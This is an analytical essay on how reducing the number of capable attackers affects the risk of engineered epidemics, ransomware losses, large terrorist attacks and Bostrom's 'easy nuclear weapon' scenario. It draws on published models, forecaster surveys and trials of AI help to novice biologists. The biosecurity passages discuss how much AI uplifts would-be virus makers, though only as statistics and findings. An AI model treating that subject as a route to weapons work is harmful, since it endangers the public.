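Public records miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters gave up. For ricin, a poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least thirty times the rate of public incidents.

Difficulty may also have deterred some people who would otherwise have tried to start an epidemic. Experts told Righetti that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, might have turned to viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Some apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist ideologies would welcome an epidemic, and a loner has fewer allies whom it could harm. If difficulty has held such people back, past attempts are a poor guide to how many people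 would try once AI had made the work easier. Batalis points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether missing knowledge or something else prevented more.

Attempts may also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and reports of one attack can lead people to imitate it. If attempts do come in waves, an average rate over decades would understate the danger in some years and overstate it in others.

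The survey that Righetti drew on gave much higher attempt rates than those in the model, at about one in 100,000 a year for biology PhDs and one in ten million for non-experts. He gave these answers little weight because some looked absurd, with two people putting the rate at one in a thousand. Even at the survey's typical rates, an epidemic would be far from certain. With the number of capable people in the AI scenario, the chance of one within ten years would be 64%, and a tenfold cut in that number would lower it to 10%.

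### What other forecasters think

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) reviewed the model in spring 2025. They read a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates, and could revise them after seeing each other's reasons. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% today and 0.6% in the AI scenario. For the experts alone, the medians were 0.2% and 0.6%.

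At the reviewers' 0.6% a year, the ten-year chance is 5.8%, and a tenfold cut in the number of capable people lowers it to 0.6%. The median expert expected AI to raise that number from 75,000 to only 350,000. In the experts' estimates, too, risk rises more slowly than the number of capable people, since it triples while the number grows nearly fivefold.

The reviewers disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. On some inputs, individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radical, and two argued the opposite. Three decided against raising the attempt rate in the AI scenario, one of them because it seemed too speculative. The reviewers had seen Righetti's figures before giving theirs, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

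A larger survey avoided that problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert gave a yearly chance of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. The question did not require a lone attacker, which may partly explain why these figures are higher than the model's 0.15% and 1.05%.

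AI researchers and executives are more worried. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost all the AI leaders it had asked in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear. It also described a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons by 2030 at 12%, defined as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. That category covers much more than lone attackers with viruses. If all of the 12% came from independent attackers, a tenfold cut in their number would lower it to 1.3%.

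### How far AI helps novices

In Righetti's scenario, the rise to 981,000 capable people assumes that a controlled trial finds AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus of a certain difficulty within three months. AI had not met this condition by mid-2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks that model making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

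So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the top of the range was 2.35. If AI multiplied the number of capable people without biology PhDs by 2.35, and nothing else changed, the yearly chance in Righetti's model would rise only from 0.16% to 0.22%.

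AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The contrast with the laboratory trial might suggest that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill, and that the lack of manual skill would keep N low even as the models improve.

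Two analyses from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio dispute this. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts with colleagues from the research institute RAND and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

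Automation could make manual skill even less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, supply it and fix some of its failures. Turner also notes that the experiments do not show that novices could do dangerous work there.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results of the laboratory trial came out, and reported the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median respondent expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought the risk of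 an outbreak would only about double if, in a future trial, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

Righetti's inputs give almost the same answer. If the two less trained groups had five times as many capable people, with the number of PhDs and all attempt rates unchanged, the yearly chance would roughly double, from 0.16% to 0.33%. The close match is partly luck, because the forecasters' question also covered laboratory accidents. But in both cases the risk grows much more slowly than the number of capable novices, because much of the risk comes from people who do not need the help.

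## Frequent attacks: ransomware losses and the largest terrorist attack

The chance of at least one attack in a decade is a useful measure of the danger from engineered epidemics, which may never happen, but not from ransomware, which claims victims every day. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand money. Ransomware groups claimed roughly 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025, according to figures that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cite in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. With a tenth as many attackers, there would still be about two victims a day.

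A tenfold cut in the number of capable attackers can still do a lot of good, because it lowers the total harm and makes a very large attack less likely.

### A model of ransomware losses

Murray, of the risk-research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues model nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They want to estimate how much AI adds to each of these numbers, so they need a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The example here is part of that baseline and uses data from 2025 or earlier.

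The ransomware example concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. A gang gets in through a software flaw the firm has not fixed, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Each gang counts as one actor, so N is the number of gangs.

| Input | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
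| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

An attack has a 6.4% chance of success, where success means that the gang both steals and encrypts the data, whether or not the victim pays. About 30% of victims pay, on average $550,000, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs much more, and the two together average about $0.8 million per successful attack.

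The number of gangs is mostly guesswork. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminals and gangs that rent ransomware from larger services, and assume that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then keep only the share that attack firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten.

They compare three estimates of how many attacks a gang makes each year: 150 based on the hours ten people can work, 350 based on known numbers of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a gang would need to keep its members motivated. They settle on 200, giving most weight to the estimate based on working hours.

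Ten gangs that each make 200 attacks a year make 2,000 in total. At a success rate of 6.4%, 128 of those attacks succeed, and victims lose $0.8 million to each, or $102 million in total.

### What a tenfold cut saves

A tenfold cut leaves one gang, which makes 200 attacks a year. The table continues with two further cuts in the number of attacks.

| Attacks a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Expected losses |
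|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 128 | about 100% | $102 million |
| 200 | 12.8 | 99.9998% | $10 million |
| 20 | 1.3 | 73% | $1 million |
| 2 | 0.13 | 12% | $0.1 million |

The first tenfold cut has no visible effect on the chance of at least one successful attack, but it prevents about $92 million a year in losses. Attacks would have to become a thousand times rarer before a year without a successful one was likely, and by then almost all of the losses would be gone.

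Because the harm is additive, removing a gang saves its victims about $10 million a year, however many of the other nine remain. Police could justify spending up to $10 million to put any one of the ten out of action for a year. If they judged their work by the chance of at least one successful attack, it would seem to achieve nothing until the tenth arrest.

The gang collects only about $2.1 million of the $10 million. Most of the harm comes from the disruption, so a policy that stopped victims from paying would leave most of the losses in place unless it also discouraged gangs from attacking.

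### How far to trust the multiplication

Murray and colleagues describe the $102 million as the result of simple multiplication and advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their main results come from simulations that draw each input from a range many thousands of times, because multiplying the most likely values does not give the average loss. The number of gangs, for example, is most likely 10 but could be 40 and cannot be negative, so its average is well above 10.

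When attackers have help from the AI models of late 2025, the simulated losses have a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year. That range is based on estimates from an AI model playing the role of five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts who studied the same scenario expected AI to add far more damage than the model did.

A tenfold cut would save about $8 million a year at the bottom of the simulated range and $1.6 billion at the top, so whether a policy is worth its cost depends heavily on the inputs.

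The benefit of the cut also depends on nobody taking the place of the gangs that disappear. The remaining gangs probably wouldn't attack much more often, since they already have tens of millions of small firms to choose from and are limited by their own working hours. New groups are a bigger problem. In February 2024, police disrupted LockBit, which had been the most active ransomware service, with about 190 gangs and individuals renting its software. This evidently didn't remove the people who used the service, since the number of groups that publicly list their victims then rose from 43 to 68.

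The effect also depends on which services close. Murray and colleagues cite one count in which three services accounted for 53% of attacks. A policy that closed nine tenths of the services but missed those three would therefore prevent fewer than half of the attacks.

An average loss of $0.8 million can include a few losses that are far larger. In a survey by the security company Sophos, firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million reported a median ransom demand of $330,000 but a mean of $1.7 million, so a few very large demands must have raised the mean. Murray and colleagues warn that rare catastrophic attacks may contribute much of the expected harm and that their method does not model such attacks separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. Researchers have calculated that chance for terrorism, where the largest attack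 on record killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

### How often an attack as large as September 11 should happen

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a freak event or to be expected given the amount of terrorism worldwide. They used a database of 13,274 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 that each killed at least one person. They classed an attack as catastrophic if it killed at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. The next deadliest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

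An attack of that size had happened only once, which is too little data to estimate the chance by counting, so they fitted a curve to the smaller attacks and extended it. Only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, 7.5% of the total, matter for the fit, because less deadly attacks follow a somewhat different pattern.

The sizes of these 994 attacks fit a power law, a curve on which multiplying the death toll by some factor always makes attacks rarer by the same proportion. If an attack kills at least ten people, the chance that it kills at least x is

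(x/10)^(−1.4).

An attack that kills ten times as many people is therefore about 25 times rarer. For 2,749 deaths the formula gives 0.000385, or about one in 2,600. With 994 attacks, the expected number of catastrophic ones is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000385)^994 = 32%.

This is the same basic formula, but the exponent is now the number of attacks that killed at least ten people, and "success" means an attack at least as large as September 11. The data exclude plots that failed or that police stopped.

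The estimated chance of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on where the curve starts. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a single power law to every deadly attack, the estimate was 18%, but the curve predicted that only 4.0% of those attacks would kill ten or more people, about half the true share. They chose to start the curve at ten deaths because the gap between the curve and the data is smallest there.

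Their main method also allows for luck in the historical record. They removed September 11 from the data so that it would not affect the estimate of its own probability, then drew 13,274 attacks at random from the rest, with repeats allowed. They fitted the curve to this sample and calculated the chance of a catastrophic attack, then repeated the process for a total of 10,000 rounds and averaged the results. With a power law, the average chance was 30%, or 35% when they also re-estimated the curve's starting point in every round.

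Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fitted the data about as well. Both drop faster for very large attacks, so they gave lower chances of one as large as September 11. Clauset and Woodard estimated the overall chance at 11% to 35% over the forty years and concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier.

They then forecast the chance of an attack at least as large between 2012 and 2021, using three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

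| Curve | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, with 400 attacks a year | With 2,000 a year | With 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The middle assumption is that attacks continue at their 2007 level. The number of attacks matters at least as much here as the choice of curve, and Clauset and Woodard conclude that less frequent terrorism would probably make a catastrophic attack less likely.

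### The same cut for small and large attacks

A tenfold cut in the number of terrorists would reduce the number of attacks tenfold if those who remained were as active as those removed. The next table uses the simple power law and applies such a cut to the middle forecast, which implies 20,000 deadly attacks in ten years. About 8.3% of the attacks kill at least ten people, which was the average for the years before the forecast.

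| Deaths in one attack | Expected attacks in ten years | Chance of at least one | After a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 20,000 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10 or more | 1,650 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 100 or more | 66 | about 100% | 99.9% |
| 500 or more | 6.9 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 or more | 2.6 | 93% | 23% |
| 2,749 or more | 0.64 | 47% | 6% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.10 | 10% | 1% |

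Every row describes the same terrorists and the same tenfold cut. For attacks that kill at least a hundred people, at least one success is nearly certain with or without the cut, which lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. For attacks that kill at least a thousand, the cut lowers the probability by 70 percentage points, the most any tenfold cut can achieve. For attacks the size of September 11, it lowers the probability by seven eighths.

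So whether at least one success is almost certain depends on which harm counts as a success. Governments may be unable to end terrorism but still able to make attacks that kill thousands less likely.

The cut also makes the worst attack of the decade smaller. There is an even chance that the worst attack kills more than about 2,600 people before the cut, and more than about 500 after it. The drop is about fivefold rather than tenfold because death tolls vary so much that even a tenth as many attacks may include a very large one.

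A tenfold cut would reduce the expected number of deaths from terrorism by 90%, because deaths add up across attacks. In 2019, nearly 8,500 attacks killed about 20,300 people, including 5,460 of the attackers, according to the *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. A tenth as many attacks of the same kind would have killed about 2,000 people. For a government that cares mainly about total deaths, this is reason enough for the cut, even if deadly attacks still happened every day.

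### What happened between 2012 and 2021

No terrorist attack in those ten years killed as many people as September 11, but this is weak evidence about the forecast. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gave a 54% chance of that outcome and the log-normal curve 81%, so the result favours the log-normal curve by only 1.5 to 1. If there had been 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law would have given a 6% chance of that outcome, and the result would count heavily against it.

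The number of attacks seems to have stayed well below that level. Terrorist attacks peaked at about 17,000 in 2014, according to START data reported by Maryland Today (2020), the University of Maryland's news site, and had halved by 2019. These figures include attacks that killed nobody. In earlier decades, 39% of the attacks in START's database were deadly. At that rate, about 6,600 attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019 would have been deadly.

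Even those numbers are too high to compare directly with the forecast, because START defines terrorism more broadly. Its database has nearly three times as many deadly attacks as the one used for the forecast, over almost the same period. Dividing by that ratio gives roughly 2,300 for 2014 and 1,150 for 2019, so the middle assumption of 2,000 a year was probably not far off, although the ratio may have changed since 2007.

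### Are attack sizes independent?

The calculation assumes each death toll is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The journal printed the article with several replies from statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, and some of them questioned this assumption.

Attack sizes could follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent, so the good fit does not show independence (Schoenberg 2013). Earthquakes cluster, with aftershocks following a large one, and Schoenberg expects terrorism to behave somewhat similarly. Mohler (2013) cites studies in which one attack makes others more likely over the following weeks and months. Rates can also change permanently. For example, assassins killed three American presidents between 1865 and 1901 (White 2013). Someone who projected that rate forward in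 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

Clustering in time makes forecasts less certain but has little effect on the tenfold test for the largest attacks. Suppose half of all decades have 4,000 deadly attacks and the other half have 36,000, so the average is still 20,000. The chance of an attack the size of September 11 is then 40% instead of 47%. After a tenfold cut, it is 6% with or without clustering.

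Mohler modelled the changing rate of attacks directly, allowing for clustering, and expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths in 2012–2021. This supports the middle forecast, which implies 1,650 such attacks.

Researchers disagree more about the shape of the curve at very large sizes. For bombings, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 37% chance of at least one attack the size of September 11 in forty years. Mohler noticed that the power law fits the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly, so he fitted a separate curve to bombings with at least 80 deaths and got about 4%. Schoenberg suggests another curve with a thinner tail, which might make September 11 an outlier after all.

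Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, ranges that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The published ranges may therefore be too narrow.

Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that flexible curves can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that the power law is the only one of these curves for which researchers have proposed a mechanism in terrorism. They added that their method does not require attacks to be independent and that a more detailed model could include correlations between them. The first point is a fair reply to Mohler, who admits that 40 to 50 attacks may be too few to estimate the tail. But a mechanism that explains attacks with a hundred deaths may not apply to attacks with thousands.

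If the true chance is only 4%, a tenfold cut in the number of attackers lowers it by less than four percentage points. A thinner tail therefore weakens the case for the cut, but it doesn't bring the probability close to 100%.

The assumption that matters most for policy is that every deadly attack has the same chance of becoming a catastrophe, about one in 35,000 in the simple calculation. Mohler doubts this because September 11 took an unusual amount of planning and coordination. If attacks of that kind come from a few capable groups, the number of ordinary bombings and shootings is little help in predicting how often such attacks will happen.

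The data partly support both views. Between 1999 and 2006, the number of deadly attacks per year rose from 180 to 3,555, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. This suggests that the number of moderately large attacks grows in proportion to the number of small ones. But very large death tolls are relatively more common in the records from before 1998, which cover mainly international attacks. Clauset and Woodard infer that domestic attacks are less likely than international ones to become catastrophic.

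This affects which attackers a government should try to stop. Suppose that 1% of attacks come from groups capable of something like September 11, and that these attacks account for the whole 47% risk. A policy that prevented nine tenths of the other attacks would cut the total number almost tenfold and save many lives, but the risk of another September 11 would still be 47%. Preventing nine tenths of the attacks by the capable groups would lower that risk to 6%, although the total number of attacks would fall by less than 1%.

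## The thought experiment of easily made nuclear weapons

Attacks as large as September 11 are rare partly because they are hard to carry out. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He concluded that civilisation would almost certainly not have survived unless governments had been able to watch nearly everyone and stop them from making bombs. In such a world, a tenfold cut in the number of capable people would not prevent an attack, but it could still save most of the cities that would otherwise be destroyed.

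### Glass, metal and a battery

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's version of the story, Szilard also realises that a bomb needs only household materials, and tries to keep this secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and everyone he tells might pass the secret on. If the American government bans nuclear physics, the students it expels will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. Scientists abroad will make the discovery on their own.

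Once the secret is out, governments can confiscate glass and batteries, but some people will hide theirs. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the optimistic ending, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone who has the banned materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

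The argument behind the story requires only a large population in which a small share of people would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". They don't have to work together, since each can destroy a city alone. In a note, he observes that the probability of a unilateral act "tends to one as the number of actors increases".

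The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing individuals and at cooperating with each other. Devastation here means that at least 15% of humanity dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

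### A tenfold cut with 800 attackers

Suppose that all 8 billion people (N) could make such a bomb, and that one in ten million (p) would use it and succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 800. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people.

A tenfold cut in N, perhaps by keeping batteries from nine tenths of humanity, leaves 80 expected attacks, and the chance of no attack is still less than one in 10^34. The table shows the effect of further cuts if each attacker picks one of 500 large cities at random.

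| Expected attacks | Chance of at least one | Cities destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | about 100% | 399 |
| 80 | about 100% | 74 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 8% | 0.08 |

The first cut saves about 325 cities, but at least one attack is still certain. Governments would have to stop 99.9% of the attackers to have an even chance of no attack.

The harm lies between one-time and additive. Each bomb can destroy another city, but when there are 800 of them, many fall on cities already in ruins, so the first tenfold cut reduces the losses only about fivefold. The harm also isn't proportional to the number of cities lost. The world economy could hardly function after losing 399 of its 500 largest cities, but it might recover from losing 74.

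The first explosion would also change p. Bostrom expects it to give other people the idea, which would make more attacks likely, while governments would respond with far harsher policing.

### Why Bostrom expects little from fewer attackers

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would lower the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the death toll could about equally well be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

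The next table shows how many attacks would kill 15% of humanity in each case, if no two attacks hit the same people.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Are 800 enough? | Are 80 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | no | no |
| 10 million | 120 | yes | no |
| 100 million | 12 | yes | yes |
| 1 billion | 2 | yes | yes |
| Everyone | 1 | yes | yes |

Four of the five equally likely cases end in devastation with 800 attackers, and three do with 80, so the tenfold cut lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. This agrees with Bostrom's estimate, which implies that a tenfold cut (a little more than three halvings) would remove between a sixth and a third of the risk.

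He therefore looks for much stronger measures. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. If a single attack could kill billions, every state would have to take part, so he also sees a need for strong global governance. Bostrom does not recommend all this, and he warns that it could help despots stay in power. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) finds this kind of argument for an intrusive state hard to answer, even though he is a libertarian.

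Cutting the number of dangerous people looks more useful when a technology is new. It may at first require special equipment and training, so only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Bostrom thinks screening applicants for those jobs could reduce the risk meaningfully and allow more time to develop other defences.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge

The secret of the easy bomb could also leak without malice. A physicist might publish it, believing that openness is safer. Bostrom and colleagues applied the formula to well-meaning people and call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In this version of the formula, p is the chance that a person mistakes a harmful action for a good one.

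Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

As a group grows, its average judgement tends to improve, but its most optimistic member becomes more likely to be badly wrong. When anyone can act alone, that member decides for everyone. A shared decision rule can prevent this without removing anybody. Take again the forty people who each have a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful project:

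| Arrangement | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| All forty decide for themselves | 99.9% |
| A tenfold cut leaves four, who decide for themselves | 50% |
| All forty let the tallest person decide | 16% |
| All forty hold a majority vote | less than one in a million |

The tallest-person rule is a deliberately silly example from Bostrom and colleagues, but it works much better than the tenfold cut. The vote does best, provided that people's errors are independent. Scientists have used such rules. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together at a conference the next year.

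People may also correct for the curse on their own. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others have doubts, so a rational scientist will often hold back. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is 99% if they all follow their first impressions and about 43% if they all reason this way. By the same formula, the chance for scientists who reason this way stays near 42% however large the group becomes, so a tenfold cut in a large group of them would barely change it. A majority vote among the fifteen would lower the chance to 2%.

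Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that existing institutions already keep many such mistakes from doing harm. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little damage, because later trials test for side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Shared rules can also block good actions as well as bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going.

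A person who wants to destroy a city will ignore any vote. Shared rules can still help if they stop well-meaning experts from publishing the method, because this keeps the number of capable attackers, N, small.

### Amodei's version for AI and biology

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes a similar argument about a technology that may soon exist. He fears that AI could guide an ordinary person step by step, over weeks or months, through making a biological weapon, which is why he warns of malicious people that "sooner or later one of them will do it".

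His forecast is more cautious than that sentence. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk over "millions of people and a few years of time". Righetti's estimates for engineered epidemics lead to much the same view. They imply that each capable person has a 1 in 93 million chance of causing an epidemic in a given year, so ten million capable people would have a 42% chance of causing at least one in five years. A tenfold cut in their number would lower this to 5%.

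Amodei's argument therefore supports limiting access more strongly than Bostrom's story does. A tenfold cut in capable attackers removes most of the risk when the expected number of attacks is about 0.5, but it can't prevent the first attack when that number is 800.

### Whether any weapon could be so easy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easily made nuclear weapons. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that many people claim small groups can do more and more damage, but he has never seen data showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy, because people can imagine equally extreme cases in which a powerful government is the danger.

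Hanson quotes two people who reached similar conclusions. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago, because mass destruction takes cooperation. Anders Sandberg, one of the researchers who described the unilateralist's curse, compared how many people different weapons could kill in theory. Nuclear weapons could kill about as many people per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

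This is good evidence against mass destruction becoming steadily easier, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery that makes it easy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would not know of fire and would have no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that burned everything in its path.

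Some people argue that if such a simple disaster were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while a person who understands the science can search for a dangerous one. He regards it as an open question whether any such "recipes for ruin" exist on Earth, and calls the view that none do the Friendly World Hypothesis.

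Doubt about whether the technology exists lowers the risk but doesn't make the tenfold cut any better at preventing the first attack. If there is a 10% chance that someone will discover an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, and 800 attacks would follow, the chance of at least one attack is 10%. It stays at 10% after a tenfold cut in the number of capable people, because the discovery would still lead to 80 attacks.

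### Whether the willing share is fixed

The example of 800 attackers also assumes that one person in ten million is willing to attack, whatever governments do. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this group, the apocalyptic residual, can grow or shrink. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism drives many people like her to extremes, so mass surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to stop.

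A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, but the effect could matter. If surveillance stopped 90% of attackers but also tripled the number of people willing to attack, 240 attacks would remain instead of 80. Ćirković would prefer to deradicalise people and to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

The share of people willing to attack can also change for no obvious reason. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. Murderers seem to copy one another. Past rates of violence are therefore a poor guide to how many people would use a new weapon.

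### Whether willing people are able

Skill matters a great deal for biological weapons, but not in Bostrom's story, where anyone can connect a battery. Amodei suspects that ability and motive rarely go together, because a person who can make a virus has probably spent years in disciplined study and has a promising career to lose. AI could give the same ability to people with less to lose.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people might still not use it. Many are too unstable to follow a plan for months, and a disease may not appeal to someone with fantasies of military violence. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, put a lot of time and effort into their plans.

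If he is right that experts are less willing to attack, taking a capability away from non-experts does more good than the formula predicts. Suppose 1% of the 8 billion people are experts, and one expert in 100 million would attack, compared with one in ten million of the others. If everyone is capable, there are about 800 attackers. If only the experts are capable, the expected number is 0.8. The hundredfold cut in capable people therefore removes 99.9% of the expected attackers and lowers the chance of at least one attack to 55%.

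Righetti assumed the opposite about biology PhDs in the model of engineered epidemics. If experts are ten times as willing as the others, there are about 870 attackers when everyone is capable. The same hundredfold cut leaves 80, and at least one attack is still certain.

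## A civilisation that many people could end

The attackers in Bostrom's story could each destroy a city. Sotos considers people who could each end civilisation alone, for example by releasing an engineered disease, and calculates how long civilisation would last among them. If the danger never changes, a tenfold cut in their number makes civilisation last about ten times as long. One of them is still practically certain to act eventually, so the cut makes almost no difference to the chance of survival over a long enough period. The value of the extra time depends on what people can do with it.

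### The median survival time

Sotos writes E for the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, which is N under another name, and P for the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is then

(1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the number of years after which this probability has fallen to one half. Setting the expression equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives y = ln 2 / (−E × ln(1 − P)). For small P, this is close to ln 2/(EP), and ln 2 is about 0.69, so

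median survival time ≈ 0.7/(EP).

The product EP is the expected number of civilisation-ending attacks per year. A tenfold cut in E divides this rate by ten and multiplies the median survival time by ten, whatever the starting values. The average survival time is somewhat longer than the median because a few civilisations last many times the median. Sotos shows that the average is always less than 1/(EP), but very close to it when P is small.

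If a thousand people each have a one in a thousand chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time is about 0.7 years, and its chance of lasting 25 years is about one in 70 billion. Cutting the number to a hundred raises the median to seven years and the chance of lasting 25 years to 8%, but the chance of lasting a century is still below 0.01%. The same cut raises the chance of lasting five years from 0.7% to 61%, a benefit that a government would miss if it looked only at the risk over a century.

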